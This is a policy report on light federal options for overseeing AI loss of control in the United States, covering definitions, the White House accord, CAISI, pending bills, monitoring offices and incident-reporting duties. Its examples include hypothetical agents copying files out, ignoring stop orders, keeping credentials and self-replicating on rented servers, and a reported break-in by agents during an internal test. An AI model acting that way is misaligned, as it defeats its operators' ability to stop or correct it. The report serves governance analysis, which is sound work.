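# Light federal options for overseeing AI loss of control in the United States

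## Who answers for AI loss of control today, and three light ways to assign the job

AI researchers and lawmakers use the term "loss of control" for cases where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who built it or run it, and those people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The system need not be conscious or hostile. In a modest case, an operator might tell an agent, an AI program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, to tidy a company's files. The agent starts copying the files to an outside server, ignores an instruction to stop, and has by then picked up passwords that let it carry on after the operator closes its account.

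Serious cases of AI loss of control are most likely to arise at the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. As of early December 2026, no federal body in the United States has a legal duty to watch for loss of control at these companies or respond to it. Proposals to change this range from a small office that collects reports to a ban on building certain systems. At the lighter end, Congress or the president would make some body legally responsible for the risk without giving it a general power to license or approve AI models. This report calls that approach minimal designation and the body it names the responsible office.

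### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Loss of Control Playbook*, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. To sort cases by seriousness, they placed twelve scenarios from the AI literature on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They used these axes to define three degrees of loss of control.

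- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. They stay below the level of economic damage at which the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies count something as a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers events that are as severe and as permanent as events can be, such as human extinction.

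The file-copying agent would be a Deviation. If it had got into the systems that run a regional power grid, and engineers had needed weeks to remove it, it would be Bounded.

The exact boundaries are unreliable because the twelve data points are imagined scenarios, economic impact stands in for both axes, and the scales are arbitrary. Stix and colleagues also say the lines are not exact. The scheme still helps in working out what a government could usefully do. A government cannot respond to an extinction after the fact, so a federal duty is useful mainly for Bounded events and for Deviations that somebody should have noticed were about to become Bounded.

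Definitions also differ on whether lost control can be regained. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert consensus document, loss of control implies no clear path to regaining it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not include that condition. A law using the first definition would not apply until the situation was close to hopeless.

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) chose a broad definition instead. In their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), loss of control includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope, alters its safety constraints without authorization, pursues unintended goals, or subverts shutdown mechanisms. The last item on the list is behavior so unpredictable as to be "harmful to humanity". Because the items are joined by "or", any one of them is enough,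 and the harm requirement most naturally applies only to the last. On that reading, a customer-service bot that issues an unauthorized refund counts as a loss-of-control scenario. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will produce false alarms and make people skeptical of real loss of control, and this definition seems likely to produce such alarms.

The definition at the top of this section falls between the two. It covers only cases where the people in charge cannot reliably stop the system, which excludes the refund. It includes Bounded events because it applies whether or not those people can eventually stop the system.

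The playbook identifies two causes of loss of control: misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and malfunction, which could persist even if researchers solved alignment completely. Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expect that capabilities will probably keep growing, that economic and strategic pressure will push companies and governments to give AI systems wider access and more permissions, and that at some point one fault will be enough. They don't assign a probability to any of this. The weakest part of the argument is access, since people decide how much to grant and could decide differently. But naming a responsible office makes sense even without their stronger claim, as long as the risk is not negligible and the duty adds little burden.

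### Who holds the job now

The administration's main answer so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" here just means AI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order of the same day told agencies to use the new name wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by November 28.

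The Accord has four layers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
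2. empower an internal team to check that those controls work and to fix what does not;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. designate an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them.

The clause about unintended hacking is the closest the Accord comes to covering loss of control, and it is fairly close. It also covers models in training, while many proposals cover models only on release. The text gives the government no role after the signing, and the reports go to the company's own board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and work out standards, but they did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing.

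The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding" (IANS, 2026, *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged that as the technology develops, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

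Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post. It looks more like a responsible office, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its announced purpose is to coordinate the federal effort so that America keeps its lead and all Americans benefit, and to talk to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

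The Force is a coordinating committee with very senior members, which is some help in a crisis because Clayton can presumably call the president. But its announced purpose gives it no duty concerning loss of control, and a president can dissolve a task force as quickly as he formed it.

The Force followed up on December 3 by meeting all six signatories (the White House now lists SpaceX where it had listed xAI), and it came away with the dates reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to have formed its internal team, hired its external auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the minimum internal standards are to be working, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The dates are an improvement because an outsider can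 check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the White House attached no penalty to missing one.

Other parts of the government each handle part of the problem. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to arrange the secure deployment of frontier models through a prerelease review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the review as voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

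The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reviews the founding memorandum, which focuses throughout on misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Prosecutors need a wrongdoer, and there may not be one when a model escapes its developer's control.

The claim that nobody holds the duty rests on elimination, since each of these bodies either coordinates, works only with companies that agree, or looks for human criminals. In November a cross-party group of House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus means to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to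 work out what went wrong. This is some indirect evidence that no agency has the job, because legislators don't usually volunteer for work an agency already does.

### Three options and two yardsticks

An invented case helps show how each option would work. Suppose a developer discovers on a Friday evening that an unreleased model has been running copies of itself on rented servers for four days, and that the developer's engineers cannot find all the copies.

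With a monitoring office, Congress names a body, requires developers to report loss-of-control events to it within a set time, and tells it to analyze the reports and warn those who can act. On the Friday in question, the developer must call the office, and an official responsible for handling such reports answers. The office cannot order anyone to do anything, so its influence depends on how the president, Congress and other agencies use what it learns.

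Standby powers are legal authority that Congress enacts in advance and that stays dormant until an activation trigger, which is an event or an official finding. Two current bills would let a cabinet secretary issue an emergency order against a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Commerce Secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Homeland Security Secretary. On the Friday, the secretary would make the finding and then order the developer, and perhaps the server companies, to shut things down. But the secretary has to know enough to make the finding, and a standby power does not supply the information or the staff to judge it.

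If-then commitments take effect earlier. A developer commits that if a model can do X, it will do Y. X is a capability threshold, meaning a defined level of what the model can do. Putting the commitment into law makes it mandatory. If the law had required any model able to copy itself to stay in a sealed environment, the developer would have had to seal this one weeks before the Friday. This works only if lawmakers or regulators pick the right X ahead of time, the tests detect it, and somebody checks that Y happened.

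The three options can be combined. A reporting duty supplies information for using a standby power, and a breached if-then commitment can trigger that power. All three need a coverage threshold, a size test based on computing power, spending or revenue that determines which companies the law covers.

This section compares the options by their burden on innovation and by the government's readiness to respond. For developers, the burden is staff time, delayed releases, secrets shared with more people, and the risk of a mistaken order. The public bears some of it too, through taxes and useful products that arrive late or never. Readiness is how quickly and competently the government could learn of a loss-of-control event, decide what to do and act lawfully. Each of these steps can fail separately, so an option that fixes one may leave the whole response as slow as before.

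The current arrangement scores poorly on readiness. In the Friday case, the federal government learns only what the developer chooses to tell it. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents," including loss of control, but it is a state law. Once the federal government knew, it would be unclear which official should decide what to do, and government lawyers would have to look for authority in emergency statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

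### The heavier alternative: approval before release

The natural comparison for these light options is pre-deployment approval, under which a developer may not release a covered model until the government clears it, as with new drugs. The best-known bill of this kind is S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy that would, among other tasks, estimate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. Developers of models above a very high threshold of training computation would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for. They could not deploy a model otherwise, and violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day.

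Read strictly, S. 2938 allows a release when the developer cooperates, and a bad test result does not by itself block it. This makes the bill milder than a drug license but still much heavier than minimal designation, because every covered release passes through a federal program whether or not anyone has a particular worry about it. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) and Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.) added a House proposal that also takes the approval approach, the American AI Security Act.

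The best argument for approval is readiness. Before any emergency, an agency that tests every frontier model already has evaluators, relationships with the labs and a sense of what is normal. An agency with a standby power it hasn't used for six years might have none of these.

But approval burdens all covered models to catch the few that matter, and it requires someone to define a safe result before the science has settled what one is. It also checks models at release, so it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI test in July 2026. If much of the danger lies in what companies run internally, approval is the most burdensome option and checks models at the wrong point. How much of the danger lies there is an open question, and a lot of the comparison between light and heavy options depends on the answer.

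### The bills

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November 18 survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers most of the proposed AI legislation. The table includes only bills that bear on loss of control, so it leaves out, for instance, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Hawley and Chris Murphy (D-Conn.), which would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

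| Bill | Sponsors | Status, early December 2026 | Which option it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.), Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) | Introduced June 2026; 11 co-sponsors; Trahan is reworking it | Incident reporting and audits; standby power; ongoing safety assessments that could carry if-then commitments |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress | Standby power |
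| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (House) | Deborah Ross (D-N.C.) | Proposed | Reporting, voluntary only |
| Human Control Over AI Act (House) | Ro Khanna (D-Calif.) | Planned, not yet introduced | A hard if-then: no models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced September 2025 | Pre-deployment approval |
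| American AI Security Act (House) | Gottheimer, Lawler | Proposed November 2026 | Pre-deployment approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (both houses) | Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.), Greg Casar (D-Tex.) | Introduced September 2026 | Heavier than approval: a ban, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists |

In Khanna's row, "recursive self-improvement" means AI systems building more capable AI systems. None of the seven is just a monitoring office with mandatory reports, which is odd because that would be the most minimal option.

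The closest thing to it is a policy framework, not yet a bill, from Senator Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the framework would require developers to report material safety and security incidents promptly. Her list of incidents starts with losing control of an autonomous agent and also includes models with dangerous hacking abilities, the failure of important safeguards, and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The first item is narrower than the Hawley-Blumenthal definition and therefore more useful, because a developer's duty officer could tell during a shift whether it had happened.

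### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 3 elections. Lau and colleagues put the new margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI contributed to the result. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Data centers may well account for most of AI's effect on the vote, and anger about electricity bills does not necessarily mean support for a loss-of-control office.

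A Senate bill ordinarily needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need four Republican votes. The bill then needs Trump's signature or a veto override, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. An override would require about thirty House Republicans and eleven Republican senators. Any bill that becomes law before 2029 will probably be one Trump will accept, which favors the lighter options.

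The FRONTIER Act shows how the bargaining might go. Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not signed on to her changes. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. These changes would strengthen the bill on paper, but if Obernolte walks away, it would lose the bipartisan authorship that gave it a chance in the Senate and at the White House.

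Congress also has not settled who would handle such a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position.

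Congress is occupied with other issues in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress sits. House leaders of both parties want to include restrictions on AI chip exports in the annual defense bill, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance a permitting bill that would affect data centers' energy costs. Chip controls limit who can buy computing power abroad, but they don't address loss of control over a model in the United States.

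The Accord's first deadline, for hiring external auditors, is December 31. The current Congress ends three days later, and any introduced bill in the table that has not become law by then will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

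## An office with monitoring and reporting duties only

To set up a monitoring office that can issue warnings but not orders, Congress or the president has to choose a legal instrument, the office's duties, the powers it needs to carry them out, and where in the government to put it. Mistakes in any of these choices may not show for years, because such an office can seem to work well until its first emergency.

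### The legal instrument

An executive order is the quickest instrument. It can direct agencies to collect information and name the official responsible, but it can't require private companies to report anything unless a statute already authorizes it. The September order on the term "super intelligence," for example, changes no statute and imposes no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026).

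An administration can also undo what an earlier executive order set up. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major hacks. The board had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated, and in 2024 the board published a harsh report on how Chinese hackers had reached government email through Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese intrusion, into American phone networks.

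Congress can also fund an office through a line in an annual spending bill. This is easier than passing a separate law, but the money lapses, and House rules discourage putting new law into spending bills. CAISI operates roughly this way. It has an appropriation but, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes, no formal authorization from Congress.

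Passing a statute is slow, but only a statute can create new duties for developers, grant subpoena power, and require a hostile administration to go back to Congress before closing the office. CAISI's short history is a fair argument for a statute. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and this fall it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Representative Obernolte told a House hearing that it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency," according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

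### Duties, and the powers they need

The office's first duty is to receive reports and track what frontier models can do. The law should require developers to report, because a developer in trouble has reasons to delay.

To test models, the office also needs access to them, preferably before release and with their safeguards reduced, as well as computing power and staff who know how to use it. Some of the staff need security clearances, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon may involve classified knowledge of how weapons work.

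In the Friday case, with copies of a model loose on rented servers, investigators would find only part of the record in the developer's logs. The companies that own the servers hold the rest, and they have no particular reason to give a customer's records to a government office voluntarily. The office would need the power to subpoena those companies and to order them to preserve logs, which companies often delete on a schedule.

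Warning people takes few resources but is easy to get wrong. The office must have permission to share a developer's confidential information with whoever is in danger, and it must know whom to call. Its last duty is to report to Congress, which requires a guarantee that nobody in the White House can delay or rewrite the report.

If Congress would grant only two of these powers, compulsory reports and subpoenas look like the best choices. Companies already voluntarily let the government test their models, but their cooperation is least dependable during the events the office exists for, when lawyers are involved. A subpoena power also places almost no burden on a developer until somebody uses it.

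### CAISI as it stands

CAISI already has much of what a monitoring office would need for testing. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, as CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported. In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

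All of this depends on the companies' consent, and nothing obliges them to tell CAISI when a model gets loose.

The center also has little money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. By Transformer's count, Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. CAISI's staff is good, though. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer says many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

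The center's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months without giving a public reason. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs the Commerce Department office above CAISI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman*. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments.

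The White House then began to oversee CAISI more closely. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report in The Information, said that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to*, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought that being near the president might bring the center prominence and money. Both could be true, but the first matters more for a monitoring office, because its findings are of little use to anyone else if they don't leave the White House.

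### What H.R. 9363 would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), Obernolte's bipartisan bill, would write the center into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The details here come from the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, which the committee amended further before it voted.

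Under that text, the Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's current home. The initials would go back from CAISSI to CAISI. The center would measure risks from AI systems, run voluntary testing agreements on topics such as hacking and biological weapons, help develop voluntary standards, and compare American models with foreign ones. It could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The director would get a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That seat may be the bill's most valuable provision, because others have excluded the office from policy discussions.

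The funding is a modest $20 million a year, double the appropriation but only a third more than the $15 million Transformer counts for this year. Obernolte thinks it should be closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the center would need. Transformer's sources gave a different reason, a House rule that capped the increase at $20 million. The whole section would expire five years after enactment.

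H.R. 9363 would not make the center responsible for loss of control, which the June text does not mention. The center's duties would concern misuse, security flaws, and national and economic security. Its annual report to Congress would cover budgets, foreign competition, staffing gaps and emerging capabilities, but would not have to describe incidents, and developers would have no duty to report any. When Obernolte questioned Kratsios in July, he cited the "loss of control at OpenAI" behind the Hugging Face break-in as proof of how urgent the center's mission was, but his bill does not include loss of control in that mission. The center could probably take up the subject under a catch-all clause, but its director could lawfully choose not to.

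The confidentiality clause is a bigger problem. Information that a developer gives the center would be exempt from public-records requests, which is reasonable, since companies won't share secrets that competitors can request. But no federal, state or local government could use that information "to regulate an activity" of the developer related to it. Suppose Congress later enacts a standby power, and a developer reports a loss of control to the center. The center tells the secretary, who orders the company to shut the model down. The company's lawyers would then have a decent argument that the order rests on information the government may not use. A court might eventually decide that an emergency order is not regulation in the relevant sense. A one-sentence exception for loss-of-control events would fix the problem, and Congress should write it now if it wants to combine the options later.

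The bill may not get that far this year. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, none of the AI bills that had cleared the committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, though Obernolte hoped to combine them into one package for a December vote. The Senate also has its own bill to codify CAISI, from Todd Young (R-Ind.).

### Other places to put the job

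Five other places to house the office have some support. The table lists the main proposal for each and what that proposal would let the body demand from developers. Several of these bills would authorize much more than monitoring, so the options need to be compared by what each would offer if Congress adopted only the monitoring provisions.

| Home | Proposal | What it could demand from developers |
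|---|---|---|
| CISA, in Homeland Security | AI Kill Switch Act (reports go to the department); ROOT CAUSE Act (an investigations board) | Incident reports, under the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Energy Department | S. 2938 | Whatever the evaluation program asks for |
| Intelligence community | American AI Security Act | Access for the NSA to covered models before release |
| New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | FRONTIER Act | Registration, incident reports and the results of outside audits |
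| Industry-funded watchdog on the FINRA model | Treasury plan, no public text | Undecided |

CISA has money and an operations center that runs around the clock. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is more than 250 times CAISI's appropriation. CISA seems to be short of AI specialists, since one of the bills described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* would create a pilot program to bring them in from laboratories, universities and companies.

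The ROOT CAUSE Act, also in that package, comes closest to creating a purely investigative body. A board inside CISA would investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, find their causes and recommend fixes. It could not regulate or enforce anything, nobody would face liability on the basis of its findings, and it would need a majority vote to open an investigation. An unreleased model that copies itself onto servers its developer rents may not have hacked anybody, so it's not obvious that a board limited to cyber incidents would take the case.

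The Energy Department's laboratories have many scientists with security clearances and some of the world's largest supercomputers. According to Transformer, some House members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. That worry is fair, but Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be monitoring its own partners.

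The intelligence community has better clearances and fewer reasons to please the industry. The June executive order already gives the National Security Agency a part in developing a classified process for identifying the models that need prerelease review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The American AI Security Act would go further and require developers to show the NSA their models and training information. But its reviews concern cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, and again omit loss of control. Secrecy is the larger problem. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in the open. Classified warnings are also hard to pass quickly to a server company.

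The Under Secretary post is the most developed of the alternatives. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act as introduced, this officer would receive incident reports, explicitly including reports of loss of control, which H.R. 9363 does not provide for. The officer would also write rules within narrow limits and license the private auditors who check developers, with civil penalties for violations, so the post would do more than monitor. The June draft that preceded the bill gave the reports and licensing to the director of CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's summary lists no testing staff for the new post. If CAISI stayed in NIST, the officer who receives the reports and the staff who test models would work in different parts of the department.

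The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, without the Senate confirmation that usually goes with the title. That would fill the post faster, but an official who owes the job entirely to the secretary would find it hard to contradict the secretary in public. Trahan has since published a revised outline, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) found that no bill text had been published by November 26, so the post could still change.

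In July 2026 the administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. It resembled a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body whose independent experts would review models under federal oversight. Hassabis modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that brokerage firms fund and that takes its authority from the SEC. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised his proposal.

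Industry funding would make it easier to hire people who can test frontier models. Kratsios told the House committee that they could easily earn more in the private sector, and a body funded by fees from the richest companies in the world could pay them competitively. But FINRA does more than monitor. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it writes rules, fines members and expels people from the industry. A full copy of it would be a regulator with private employees. If the new body copied only FINRA's funding, it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and the agency supervising it would have no particular knowledge of AI. Bloomberg's sources left open how the body would be funded, what it would assess and what the SEC would do. The Accord that the companies signed in September does not create such a body.

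CAISI still looks like the best starting point of the six because it already has expertise, which takes the longest to build. Congress can add a phone line for reports and subpoena power in one bill. It would be better to send incident reports to the office that does the testing, wherever in the government it ends up.

### Two offices that watch without regulating

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents and major railroad, road and marine accidents. It cannot ground a plane or fine an airline, but Congress gave it strong investigative powers and, in 1974, made it independent of the Department of Transportation. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately after an accident. Its investigators can enter the site, inspect records and issue subpoenas that federal courts will enforce. The law keeps the board's reports out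 of lawsuits for damages, so companies can be frank with less risk. The manufacturer's own engineers take part in the fact-finding, which gives the board expertise it could not afford to hire.

The National Transportation Safety Board has a good record of getting its recommendations adopted. It has made more than 15,000 since 1967 and says that recipients have adopted over 80 percent. That figure somewhat overstates its influence, because some recommendations are easy to adopt and the board accepts alternatives. Expensive fixes can take a very long time. After a train collision in 1969, the board began urging railroads to install systems that stop a train automatically. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them at the end of 2020. Congress has funded the board throughout, with about $140 million in fiscal 2024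 for about 400 staff.

The Office of Financial Research struggled more. Congress created it inside the Treasury in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to collect data from financial firms and spot dangers to the financial system before they caused another crisis. Its legal powers were strong. It could require data from financial companies and subpoena it if they refused. Fees on the largest banks paid for the office, so it did not depend on annual appropriations.

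The Office of Financial Research started slowly, with no confirmed director until 2013. In 2015 it ran a voluntary pilot with a handful of firms to collect data on a large market in short-term loans between financial companies, where regulators could see very little. A rule made that collection mandatory in 2024. In between, the director left at the end of 2017, and the first Trump administration cut the office's budget by roughly a quarter and its staff by about a third. The office had its own source of funding, but this did not prevent the cuts because the Treasury Secretary had the decisive say over how much it spent.

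The two offices had fairly similar formal powers, so something else must explain the gap. Independence is part of it. NTSB members serve fixed terms on their own board, while the Office of Financial Research was housed within the Treasury Department. The NTSB can also send recommendations to the Department of Transportation, where the secretary must formally reply within 90 days and an agency can turn them into rules. No such agency exists for AI.

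But I suspect the largest difference is that plane crashes are public. Financial fragility is invisible until late, and people find an office that warns about it in good years a nuisance. Loss of control can be public or hidden. The break-in at Hugging Face was public, like a plane crash, and drew wide attention. A model that has started evading its monitors in internal tests is more like a buildup of bad loans, and early warnings do the most good in such cases. So an AI monitoring office might get the attention the NTSB gets only when it is too late to prevent the accident.

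### Would anyone listen?

The main objection to a monitoring office is that people with power will ignore it, and CAISI is already an example. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the withdrawal. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among Bessent, Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI.

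Britain's institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet people listen to it more than to CAISI, so a lack of formal powers can't fully explain CAISI's limited influence. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their models this summer list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the institute works with the national cyber agency. More money, more staff and access to the prime minister's office seem to have given it influence that CAISI did not get from its agreements alone. Britain may also tolerate an outspoken institute more easily because it has less at stake in these companies.

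Supporters of a named office reply that it creates accountability. In August members of Congress asked why CAISI had stopped publishing, but no statute required it to publish, and its acting director had another job. If a statute named an official and a duty, congressional committees could question that official about what the office knew on the Friday and whom it told. Democrats will run those committees from January, and Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight agenda includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The threat of a hearing is therefore fairly credible for the next two years, but it will be weaker whenever one party holds both Congress and the White House.

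An official who will be blamed for missing an event but has no power to stop one also has a strong incentive to warn about everything. After enough false alarms, the people receiving the warnings start to ignore them.

The argument from expertise is stronger. Staff who have read every incident report for three years know what an ordinary malfunction looks like and which engineer to call at each company. If Congress later gives a secretary the power to shut a model down, the secretary will need their advice immediately, when it would be much too late to start hiring. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone obeying the office in the meantime.

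The worry that such an office would give false comfort is harder to answer. CAISI has announced more than 40 evaluations, and since June the administration has kept its assessments private. Outsiders who hear that the government tested a model may feel reassured, but they can't tell whether the model did well or whether the company changed anything afterward. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays when companies also set up internal evaluators and hire external ones.

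H.R. 9363 would leave publication to the director's discretion and would require a developer's consent before the center released information the developer had supplied. A better rule would require the office to publish at least a summary of each evaluation and to note when a company declined to take part. Congress could also adopt the 90-day reply requirement from transportation law and apply it directly to developers. After receiving a recommendation from the office, a company would have 90 days to accept it or explain in writing why not. The office would still have no power to order anything, and replying would take a developer a few days of staff time. Any refusal would also be on record if the model later escaped control.

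## What developers would have to report, and how fast

A monitoring office gets most of its information from developers, so its usefulness depends heavily on how Congress words their duty to report. Three House bills would make developers report a loss of control to a federal official, and California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws. Depending on the bill or law, a developer might have to report the same event within three days or not at all.

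Representative Nathaniel Moran (R-Tex.) introduced the House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, in June. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong." The bill would create a reporting duty and little else, which makes it the closest thing in Congress to a pure monitoring bill, closer than Senator Cantwell's framework, which has no bill text. In July Moran was still its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). A lighter bill, the House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would set up a voluntary reporting program at NIST, so a developer with something to hide could choose not to report.

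In early June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which gave developers 15 days to report. By July 23, when the bill was referred to committee as the FRONTIER Act, they had cut that to 72 hours (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

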